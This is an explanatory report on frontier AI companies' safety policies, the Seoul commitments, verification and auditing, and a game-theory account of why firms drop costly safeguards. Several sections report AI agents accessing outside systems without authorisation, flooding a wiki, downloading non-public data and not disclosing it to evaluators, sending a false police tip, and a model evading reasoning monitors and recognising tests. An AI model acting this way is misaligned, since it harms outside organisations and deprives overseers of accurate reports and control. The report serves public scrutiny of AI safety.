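# Shared Safety Standards for Frontier AI Companies and the Independent Evaluation of Their Safety Efforts

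## Company safety promises and why outsiders cannot easily check them

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of general capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Since 2023 these companies have published documents, generally called frontier safety policies, on how they will identify, measure and reduce severe risks from their models. Anthropic calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. The policies began as voluntary promises. Law in California and the European Union now builds on them, but companies still usually decide for themselves whether they have kept their promises.

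OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe" harm as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. METR, a research nonprofit that tests frontier models, compared twelve safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The routes to severe harm that the policies most often cover are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research.

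### From a test result to a required protection

Most of the policies are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company has promised stronger protections. These safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filters that catch misuse, monitoring, and security around the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model.

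OpenAI's staff, for example, test a new model on tasks relevant to making biological and chemical weapons and compare the results with two thresholds, which METR reproduces. A model reaches the lower threshold, High, if it would give a novice (someone with a basic technical background in the field) meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI has promised not to release such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and to have suitable security in place during development. A model reaches the upper threshold, Critical, if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without a human. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

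OpenAI went through this sequence with GPT-6.2 Astra in late 2026. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the outcome from the model's system card, the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, results and protections. OpenAI rated the model High for biology and chemistry, Critical for cybersecurity, and High for AI self-improvement. It was the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating for self-improvement, and the company reported applying its strongest safeguards yet. The card also has a section on internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company. This use often begins before the public release, and sometimes no release follows.

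OpenAI's own staff described the threat, set the thresholds, chose the tests, interpreted the results, picked the safeguards and judged them sufficient. The card does report several unwelcome findings. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the new model showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning. But a reader who doubts one of OpenAI's judgements, such as that the biology safeguards are good enough, must rely mostly on OpenAI's account.

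### The Seoul commitments

METR proposed the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023. Anthropic published its first version that September, and OpenAI adopted its own framework by the end of the year. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an international AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to adopt such policies too. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later.

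AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) preserves the text of these commitments, which contain eight undertakings. The companies agreed to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without mitigation, to explain what they would do if a model reached one, and in extreme cases "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also agreed to assign staff and resources to these efforts and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025.

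The text also leaves companies some discretion. Their approaches "may evolve" if they explain the changes publicly. They must be transparent with the public except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They must also explain "how, if at all" outsiders help check whether they follow their own frameworks, so a company can satisfy that clause by saying that outsiders have no role.

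Supporters saw the commitments as a start. In the government's announcement, Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, said he expected them to speed up the creation of shared standards and help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto said the public and government leaders could not see enough to assess frontier risks at all. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize winner, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and said regulation would obviously have to accompany it.

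By December 2025, about ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a policy. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows nothing from six of the others: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight, including all three Chinese signatories, as having failed to honour the commitment. Over half of the existing policies dated from 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

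A promise to publish a document is easy to check, since anyone can see whether it has been published. Companies have a patchier record on promises about conduct. The same report cites research which found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on labelling AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. At a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Three of the four had yet to give the British government's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report relayed in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), and the public learned of this from journalists.

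Companies also revise their promises. METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy from September 2023 on, five of them since February 2026. The Seoul terms allow revision, and it may well be sensible in a young field, but anyone checking whether Anthropic kept a promise first has to establish which version applied at the time.

### The incidents of 2026

Until the summer of 2026, the debate over these policies was mostly about what models might do in the future. Then one developer after another reported that its own AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had accessed outside computer systems without authorisation.

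On 21 July OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running a cybersecurity test in a supposedly isolated environment. Mills (2026) adds in *Scoop*, a report for Axios, that hundreds of agents took part, that the test involved an unreleased model, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calls the case the most severe the company has seen. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, later investigated the incident from outside.

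Other announcements followed OpenAI's. Anthropic searched the records of more than 141,000 test runs and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misconfiguration at an outside testing firm. It also describes a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) from its own testing, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that a Meta model hacked another company during testing and that Google's Gemini model hacked three companies.

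All of these cases arose during testing and involved no customers. In Anthropic's case, the company had switched off the model's cyber safeguards to measure what it could do. Outsiders have less information about models still inside a company, because companies normally publish a system card only when they release a model.

The incidents varied widely in severity. In October Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website, where it was treated as spam. Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control* reports that Claude obtained aggregate voter counts from Georgia without being asked, while working on an internal statistics project. At the more serious end, Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026), relaying Fortune, describes an OpenAI model that altered an organisation's internal system and downloaded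 147,451 rows of non-public data.

The number of such episodes depends on what is counted. Mills's sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands, many of them not yet public. That figure includes failed attempts and some tests in which staff were trying to provoke misbehaviour, and the companies conduct hundreds of thousands of runs or more. The sources knew of no real-world harm from most of the episodes. OpenAI's public page listed 19 incidents in October. California, which sued OpenAI in November, says 80 incidents showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Inc. Russia (2026) reports the state's claim that most of these had not been public before, and OpenAI's reply that it investigated the Hugging Face attack in detail, published a technical report and strengthened its monitoring.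 No court has yet ruled on the charges.

### What the company knows and the public does not

The way these cases became public says a good deal about who holds the information. Google's model broke into the three companies in May; Google disclosed it on 18 September, after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics on 18 June, and the country learned of it on 24 September from its prime minister, who complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. (The portal held aggregate figures, and the government said that no personal information had been accessed.)

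The clearest example comes from a German software wiki, where outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents. The site had seen about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged, the day after the researchers published, that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the company as saying it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents. Within two weeks, OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out a voluntary disclosure process, along with its first six reports. The framework is an improvement, but OpenAI still decides which incidents to report.

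Concealment explains only part of this gap, because companies also fail to find problems. OpenAI published four June incidents together in October, and had discovered three of them only in August or September. In the case of the 147,451 rows, the model did not disclose its actions to the evaluators. OpenAI wrote in December that "measuring alignment is difficult", alignment being the degree to which a model behaves as its developers intend. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) summarises the reasons: fixed tests cover only known problems, and models can recognise a test and adjust to it. A disclosure rule therefore helps outsiders learn only about problems that a company has already noticed.

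Some of the information that companies withhold should stay private. Detailed accounts of how a model helps with a pathogen, or of where a misuse filter fails, would help people who want to cause harm. Incident records can contain other organisations' data or unfixed weaknesses, and training methods are very valuable to competitors. The Seoul text allows companies to withhold such material from the public, but asks them to share the fuller version with trusted parties such as their home governments.

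The company itself decides when the exception applies, and outsiders cannot tell a justified omission from a convenient one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party audits, says that when developers let outsiders see non-public material, they usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and which let the developer substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 with four outside evaluators give much deeper access than most, but Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI still keeps the right to withhold material on grounds of security and intellectual property.

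### Four activities that go by similar names

News reports and company statements use "evaluation", "assessment" and "audit" loosely, but the differences between them determine what a result can prove. For example, OpenAI has promised not to release a model at the High level for biology until its safeguards are good enough. Four kinds of check are relevant to this promise, and each provides different information.

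| Activity | What the assessor examines | What it could show about the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The developer's own tests, records and safeguards | OpenAI's conclusion that the safeguards suffice, with the reasons it chooses to give |
| Scorecard from public documents | Policies, system cards and other published material | Whether the promise exists in writing, and how specific it is beside those of other companies |
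| Evaluation of a model | The behaviour of one model under test | Whether the model has the dangerous ability, and whether the safeguards held against the tester |
| Audit of a company | Claims and practices, against a stated standard, using non-public information | Whether the safeguards were running on release day, and who approved the release on what evidence |

Scorecards are the easiest evidence to read too much into. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compares companies and finds that the leading ones have published fuller frameworks, though these sometimes still lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear authority over decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve policies on 65 criteria and concluded that vague wording often makes it hard to tell whether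 a company has kept a commitment. Both findings are useful, but they are about documents, so a careful company that publishes little will score badly and one that ignores an excellent policy may score well.

A model evaluation has a different blind spot. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, examined GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. CAISI tested its capabilities, security and safeguards, and listed its own results and the developer's self-reported ones as separate sources. This tells a reader quite a lot about GLM-5.2. It reveals little about how Z.ai decides what to release. (Z.ai is the former Zhipu AI, one of the Seoul signatories with no published policy at the end of 2025.)

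Only an audit examines the company itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and continuing evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Most of what is now called auditing does not meet that definition. For instance, OpenAI uses the term "adversarial auditing" for a method in which AI agents search its models for bad behaviour. The method may work very well, but it is self-assessment when OpenAI runs it on its own models.

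## How separate company policies become a shared standard

An audit checks a company against a stated standard, and each frontier developer has so far written its own. If one company promises to stop work on any model it cannot make safe, and another promises only to consider stopping, an auditor could find that both kept their word even though the public got quite different levels of protection. A common standard would help the companies too, because a safeguard that costs money or delays a release is easier to keep when competitors adopt it too.

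### Copying the first policy

Anthropic hoped that other companies would copy its 2023 policy. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) calls this a "race to the top", in which companies compete to strengthen their safeguards and their policies eventually become voluntary industry standards or shape new laws. This happened to some extent. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and some companies have since built filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons work. METR had three detailed policies to compare in August 2024 and twelve by December 2025.

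Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea, then joined Anthropic and led the rewriting of its policy. In his personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that he wanted such policies to push companies to build protections sooner, try out practices that regulators could later require, and create wider agreement about the risks. None of this needed an unbreakable promise, because he expected companies to work hard to avoid the embarrassment of going without a protection they had publicly tied to safety.

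Karnofsky gives the example of Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. To protect against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, staff had to build filters into the products, keep them cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and get partners that host the models to run the same filters. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have managed this without something very like its safety policy, though he is less sure that the result justified the effort. This is an insider's judgement, and nobody can test what would have happened without the policy, but he describes specifically how a written promise changed the work of many teams.

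Companies copy one another's safety policies, and the practice becomes a norm once a company without a policy has to explain why. The norm grows stronger when lawmakers adopt the practice, as they have in California, New York and the European Union. Substance spreads less easily, because a company can quickly copy the headings of a policy and leave out the commitments that would constrain it. Imitation can also lower the standard if the company that everyone copied weakens its own policy.

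### What the twelve policies have in common

Outside researchers can show how much the companies have copied. METR checked the twelve policies for nine elements, and the December 2025 edition of its review quotes the passages that support each count.

| Element | Policies with it, of 12 | Absent from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
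| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | none |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Testing that draws out a model's full ability | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | 12 | none |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | none |

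A company whose policy lacks one of these elements may still be doing serious work. All three policies that METR compared in 2024 had capability thresholds and conditions for halting, but those elements were no longer universal once more companies joined. The elements that all twelve share are the easiest to promise: some protection on released models, someone in charge, and a way to revise the document. The rarest element is testing that draws out a model's full ability, for instance by using a version that no longer refuses harmful requests. Without such testing, a company can conclude that its model is safe because its testers didn't try hard enough to bring out dangerous abilities.

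Companies can also make very different promises under the same heading, such as halting development. Microsoft states that it will pause if it identifies a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. OpenAI promises to halt work on a model at its Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. METR counts NVIDIA as having a commitment to halt because of a passage about "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", which does not specify who decides what is necessary. Google DeepMind lists conditions under which it may continue. Under one of them, it can treat its security as adequate if it matches or exceeds the security other companies apply to models with similar capabilities.

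xAI uses numbers. Its criteria for deployment are that a model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and gives dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures models to lie. An outsider could check these criteria more easily than most. But a model that lied in 49% of the cases would pass the second one, so a precise promise can also be a weak one.

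The policies differ just as much on timing and oversight, even among companies that all count as having "accountability". Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which METR examined, required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements. Naver aims to test every three months, and sooner if performance rises sixfold. Anthropic promised a third-party review of its procedures about once a year, while OpenAI brings in outside testers if it judges that a release warrants them and "when available and feasible". At Cohere, the chief scientist makes the final decision on whether a product is ready.

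METR's catalogue gives everyone the same vocabulary and makes omissions visible. The 2025 edition also prints the relevant passages of the EU's Code of Practice and California's law beside each element, so readers can see which voluntary practices have a legal counterpart. METR has no power beyond this. It can count how many companies follow a practice, but the count cannot establish that the practice is good enough, and METR warns that listing a policy does not mean endorsing its substance. A catalogue also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy about two months after this edition.

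### Writing the practice down

Companies were already publishing safety policies when the Seoul commitments of 2024 set a deadline for doing so and named the companies that had agreed to it. Eight signatories had still not complied by the end of 2025. Companies that sign a joint promise publicly accept an expectation, but progress stalls when those that ignore it face no consequences. The signatories also chose their own thresholds, so they agreed to have a policy without agreeing on how safe a model should be.

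An industry body can fill in some of the missing content. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are frontier developers, set out to do so in November 2024. The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes a "preliminary consensus" among member firms on five components:

- identifying the risks, with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as the agreed starting point
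- setting thresholds and giving a rationale for them
- assessing whether a model has reached a threshold
- mitigating the risk, and restricting the model if this fails
- governing the whole process, including later changes to it

Most of METR's nine elements fit somewhere on this list, including its two kinds of halting condition, which both fall under mitigation. METR records what companies wrote, while the Forum recommends what they should write, with qualifiers such as "as appropriate" and "to the extent feasible". The Forum also asks companies to explain why they chose their thresholds and how outside experts or governments contributed. METR does not count this explanation as a separate element.

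The two accounts differ on how many companies commit to restricting development and deployment when safeguards fall short. The Forum wrote that all existing frameworks included this commitment. METR later found conditions for halting deployment in nine of twelve policies, and conditions for halting development in eight. Most of the gap comes from timing, since the Forum wrote earlier and looked at only a handful of policies. Some of it comes from how generously each organization read the policies. The Forum cites the coding company Magic's policy among its examples, while METR lists Magic under halting development but not under halting deployment.

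Agreement has grown in other areas. In 2024 the Forum saw no broad consensus on whether to include risks from increasingly autonomous systems, but a year later METR listed automated AI research among the three most common threats in the policies.

The Forum gathers its guidance from practitioners. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, for example, drew on interviews and workshops with safety experts at member firms. This produces advice that companies can follow and that engineers at a new company can use without inventing everything themselves. But the companies that a standard would bind also write it, so a practice that one large member dislikes is unlikely to enter a consensus document. Firms may also ignore the Forum's briefs, which are only guidance.

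Formal standards organisations, such as the International Organization for Standardization, work differently. Their committees include people from outside the industry, and they can write requirements that an assessor marks as met or unmet. But they would need to know what to require, and in the same brief on evaluations, the Forum describes the measurement of AI safety as relatively immature, with little scientific consensus. A detailed standard written now might lock in a test that becomes outdated within months as models improve, and a looser one might add little to the existing policies. Anthropic has suggested that standards bodies and auditors could meanwhile judge whether a company's argument for safety is good enough, without prescribing a fixed list of tests.

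### Why a company might drop a safeguard that it wants everyone to keep

Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to keep a costly safeguard. The numbers below are illustrative and stand for everything a company cares about, including money, reputation and the risk of an accident.

| | B keeps | B drops |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 2, B gets 8 |
| A drops | A gets 8, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

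If B keeps the safeguard, A gets 8 by dropping it and 6 by keeping it. If B drops it, A gets 4 by dropping it and 2 by keeping it. A therefore gets 2 more by dropping it whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both drop it and get 4 each, although both would prefer the 6 they would each get if both kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Verification alone changes nothing here, because A gains 2 by dropping the safeguard even with perfect proof that B has kept it. A penalty could help, and verification would then be needed to catch a company that drops the safeguard. If the penalty is 3 and the chance of being caught and punished is *p*, the expected penalty of 3*p* outweighs the gain of 2 only when *p* is above 2/3. If *p* is 1/2, the expected penalty is 1.5, so both companies still drop the safeguard, and each can expect 2.5 instead of the 4 it would get without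 a penalty. Enforcement that is too weak to change behaviour therefore makes both worse off. A larger penalty can make up for poorer detection. With a penalty of 10, the break-even value of *p* is 1/5.

Now suppose the other payoffs stay the same, but a company that drops the safeguard alone gets a payoff of only 5, perhaps because some customers or staff would leave it. Keeping the safeguard is now A's better choice if B keeps it (6 against 5), but dropping is still better if B drops it (4 against 2). A's choice therefore depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will keep the safeguard with probability *q*, then keeping is worth 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*) to A, and dropping is worth 5*q* + 4(1 − *q*). Keeping is better when *q* is above 2/3.

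In this version, verification can work without any penalty. If A is only 60% sure that B is keeping its safeguard, A drops its own. If an auditor credibly raises that confidence to 80%, A does better by keeping its safeguard, and the same kind of evidence about A reassures B. But proof that B has dropped its safeguard gives A a good reason to do the same.

Real companies differ from A and B in several ways that matter:

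- They meet repeatedly. Suppose A expects B to answer a dropped safeguard by dropping its own for good, and A values each later round at a fraction *d* of the one before. With the original payoffs, keeping now beats dropping when *d* is above 1/2, even without an outside penalty. If B needs two rounds to notice, *d* has to exceed about 0.71, so slow detection weakens cooperation.
- There are more than two of them. A company that needs four rivals to keep their safeguards, and is 90% sure of each independently, can be only about 66% sure of all four. That is just under the 2/3 threshold.
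- Safeguards come in degrees, companies disagree about whether they work, and a company in the lead has more room to delay than one that is behind.
- The payoffs leave out everyone else. People who would suffer in an attack or accident have no row in the table, so two companies could reach their best joint result and still impose too much risk on the public.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

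Anthropic's February 2026 policy revision is the most useful real case to compare with the example, because the company explained the change by pointing to what its competitors might do. It had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. Many readers took this as an unconditional promise to pause if necessary.

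The promise always allowed for exceptions. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor heading for imminent global catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to cases where any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that its commitment was stricter.

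Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, Anthropic recommends that any developer make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal it to cause catastrophe. This would probably need security around level 4 on a scale from RAND, a US research organisation. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research, central records of its AI development, systematic checks of the model's behaviour and outside review of its risk report. It hopes to advance the industry-wide recommendations, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

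An appendix sets out how competitors' conduct would change what Anthropic does. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument for safety or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches or exceeds their level of protection. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying a release.

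Under the clause about all competitors, Anthropic will keep a burdensome safeguard if it is confident that the others keep theirs. This closely resembles the example in which dropping a safeguard alone has a payoff of 5. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the others are keeping theirs. Independent verification could supply that information, and without it the clause may never apply.

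Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. It had also become hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk is low. But a large laboratory trial had not shown that the risk is high, which left Anthropic with a weak case for asking others to act. It saw little political support for regulation, and it doubted that one company could meet the security requirements it had expected to set for later models. RAND describes the highest security level it defines as "currently not possible".

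Karnofsky adds that the old policy distorted judgement inside the company. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next major thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to build the matching protections in that time without pausing, perhaps for years. The prospect of such a long pause puts staff under pressure to find that the model has not crossed the threshold. He also rejects the idea that the race is mainly a coordination problem. He finds it implausible that the rest of the field would slow down too, and thinks a pause by Anthropic alone would probably look like a false alarm. In terms of the example, he doubts that any likely amount of reassurance would raise *q* above 2/3.

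Williams and Freund, who write for the Centre for the Governance of AI, agree that the collective problem is real, but they think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that other people would take a pause seriously as a warning because Anthropic would have to give up a great deal. A published report in which Anthropic called the risk too high and then justified a release would have much less effect. They also argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has. Without giving up much, it could also have made more promises of its own, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

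They eventually came to view the revision more favourably. Anthropic kept its existing protections and added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals. They prefer this honest retreat to pausing and falling behind, or to keeping the pledge and using the exit when it became inconvenient. The last option would have tempted Anthropic to argue that each extra risk was small. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sees this as a matter of trust, because Anthropic abandoned earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. An honest explanation does not remove that problem, because a competitor deciding whether to rely on Anthropic's next promise now has a recent example of the company changing its mind.

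Anthropic's case is weaker because it wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others rush ahead without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". So it loosened its promise because of what it expected rivals to do. That can be rational, as the example shows, but a company can always say that it doubts its competitors, and outsiders have little evidence to test the claim.

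### The call to pace the frontier

Less than seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the coordination that his company had found missing. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which he published on 12 September 2026, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own.

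Rivals responded quickly. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". But according to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

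Given the payoff example, the order of Amodei's steps makes sense. Companies are more likely to slow down together if each can see what the others are doing, and a company gives up much less by letting evaluators in than by holding back a model. Anthropic could also let evaluators in on its own, and OpenAI could match that with a specific act. Agreeing on pace is harder because the companies would need to settle what to slow, by how much and for how long. Praise on social media does not commit xAI to any of these terms.

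Zuckerberg's reply was a refusal, but it also bears on the original payoffs. If Meta delayed a model without any agreement, releasing first was not its best option in that case, and the payoffs are too pessimistic about at least some decisions. Companies have their own reason to delay an unsafe model, because they suffer from their own accidents. Still, a company that delays one model after finding a problem gives competitors no assurance that it will delay the next, when the problem may be less obvious or the commercial pressure greater.

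### Whether the floor rises

Twelve developers have published safety frameworks, which the Frontier Model Forum sees as a sign of growing industry consensus. By the simplest measure, the minimum standard has risen, since no company had such a policy in early 2023 and most of the leading developers have one now. Filters against biological misuse have also spread, which shows how a practice can become common across an industry. Anthropic demonstrated that the filters were feasible, and other companies could adopt them without giving up a release.

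By contrast, companies have backed away from more demanding promises. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute believed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". Several of the reviewers are prominent advocates of stronger action on AI risk, and they worked largely from public documents. Still, Williams and Freund had warned in the spring that other companies might use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

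The timing does not prove that Anthropic started the retreat, because the Google DeepMind policy that METR examined in 2025 already included a comparison with other companies' security. For models that could fully automate its AI research, Google DeepMind recommended security level 4, but added that the whole field would have to adopt it. Several companies seem to have reached the same conclusion about expensive safeguards, whether or not they copied it from one another.

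Promises that depend on competitors can raise or lower the common level of protection, depending on how a company writes them. Anthropic's promise to match a better safeguard at similar cost can only strengthen its protections. But a rule that accepts whatever security similar models have can keep protections weak, because two companies with weak security can each meet their own standard by pointing to the other. A minimum that applies whatever competitors do would prevent this, and Anthropic kept one by promising to maintain at least its current protections against chemical and biological weapons.

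Convergence has therefore raised the minimum standard mostly for safeguards that a company can easily keep even if others don't. For more burdensome ones, companies need either a likely penalty or good evidence that the others are keeping theirs, and both require an outsider to be able to tell whether a company has kept its promise. A tester with the same questions could check xAI's limit of 1 in 20 restricted questions in an afternoon, but would need NVIDIA to define "when necessary" before checking its promise to pause.

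## What makes a safety commitment checkable

xAI's promise is easier to check than NVIDIA's because xAI stated what it would measure and which result would count as a failure. A fully checkable commitment needs more than that. An outsider has to know what triggers the promise, how the company measures the trigger, what the company must then do and by when, who decides, which exceptions apply, and what record would show a breach.

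When it announced *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic described the core of its earlier policy as "if-then" commitments, where the "if" is the trigger and the "then" is the required action. A reader has to collect the other parts of a commitment from elsewhere in the document, often footnotes. The table collects them for the ASL-3 promise in version 2.2, which was in force from May 2025 to February 2026. ASL-3 is the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. Each level is a set of safeguards, and more capable models need higher levels.

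| Part | What Anthropic promised | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | ASL-3 applies when Anthropic cannot show that a model is far enough below a capability threshold | Little, since Anthropic makes the finding |
| Measurement | Tests, written up in an internal report | A public summary |
| Action | Put ASL-3 safeguards in place, or restrict release and further training | Whether Anthropic announced the safeguards |
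| Deadline | "Act promptly" to reduce the risk in the meantime | Nothing |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Who holds each post |
| Exceptions | Safeguards may drop if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones and poses a serious risk | Whether Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk, as it promised to do |
| Record | Reports to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body; public summaries at release; a log of policy changes | The summaries and the log |

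Some of the policy is quite precise. Anthropic promised that if it could not yet secure a model, it would not train another with comparable abilities. It defined "comparable" as having at least the same effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. If no interim protection worked, Anthropic would withdraw the first model from use or, if the problem was security, delete its weights.

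But "promptly" sets no date, and Anthropic could use interim measures if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved them as giving the same assurance as the full standard. Where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgement of either of them, which left outsiders little basis for arguing that it had misread its own policy. Anthropic also tied its public summaries to deployment. For a model it kept training or deployed only in a limited way, it expected to give the details to the US government instead, so the public would have the least information about models that stayed inside the company.

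### Rewriting a vague promise

The following sentence is invented, but its wording is typical of the policies:

> If a model may provide meaningful uplift to someone developing a biological weapon, we will take appropriate measures, which may include delaying its release.

"Uplift" means help beyond what a person could get from other sources. A company could release almost any model without breaking this promise, because it could decide that the uplift wasn't meaningful or that a line in the terms of use was an appropriate measure. Here is a version that contains all seven parts:

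> Before we release a new model, we will put a fixed set of 200 laboratory questions to a version of it that does not refuse. If it answers 120 or more correctly, we will not release it until an outside tester has spent 300 hours attacking its safeguards without getting correct answers to more than 10 of the questions. The chief safety officer decides whether the model has met this condition. Only the board can waive it, and the board must publish its reasons before the release. Within 30 days of every release, we will publish the score, the tester's name, hours and result, and the date of the decision.

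The numbers are arbitrary, and a real policy would need experts to choose them, but anyone can now see whether the company published its results within 30 days. If it reports a score of 130 without naming a tester, and the board has published no waiver, it has broken its promise. A journalist can establish this without access to the model. The tester can confirm or deny the 300 hours if its contract allows it. An auditor who has the questions and the model can run the test again and compare the scores.

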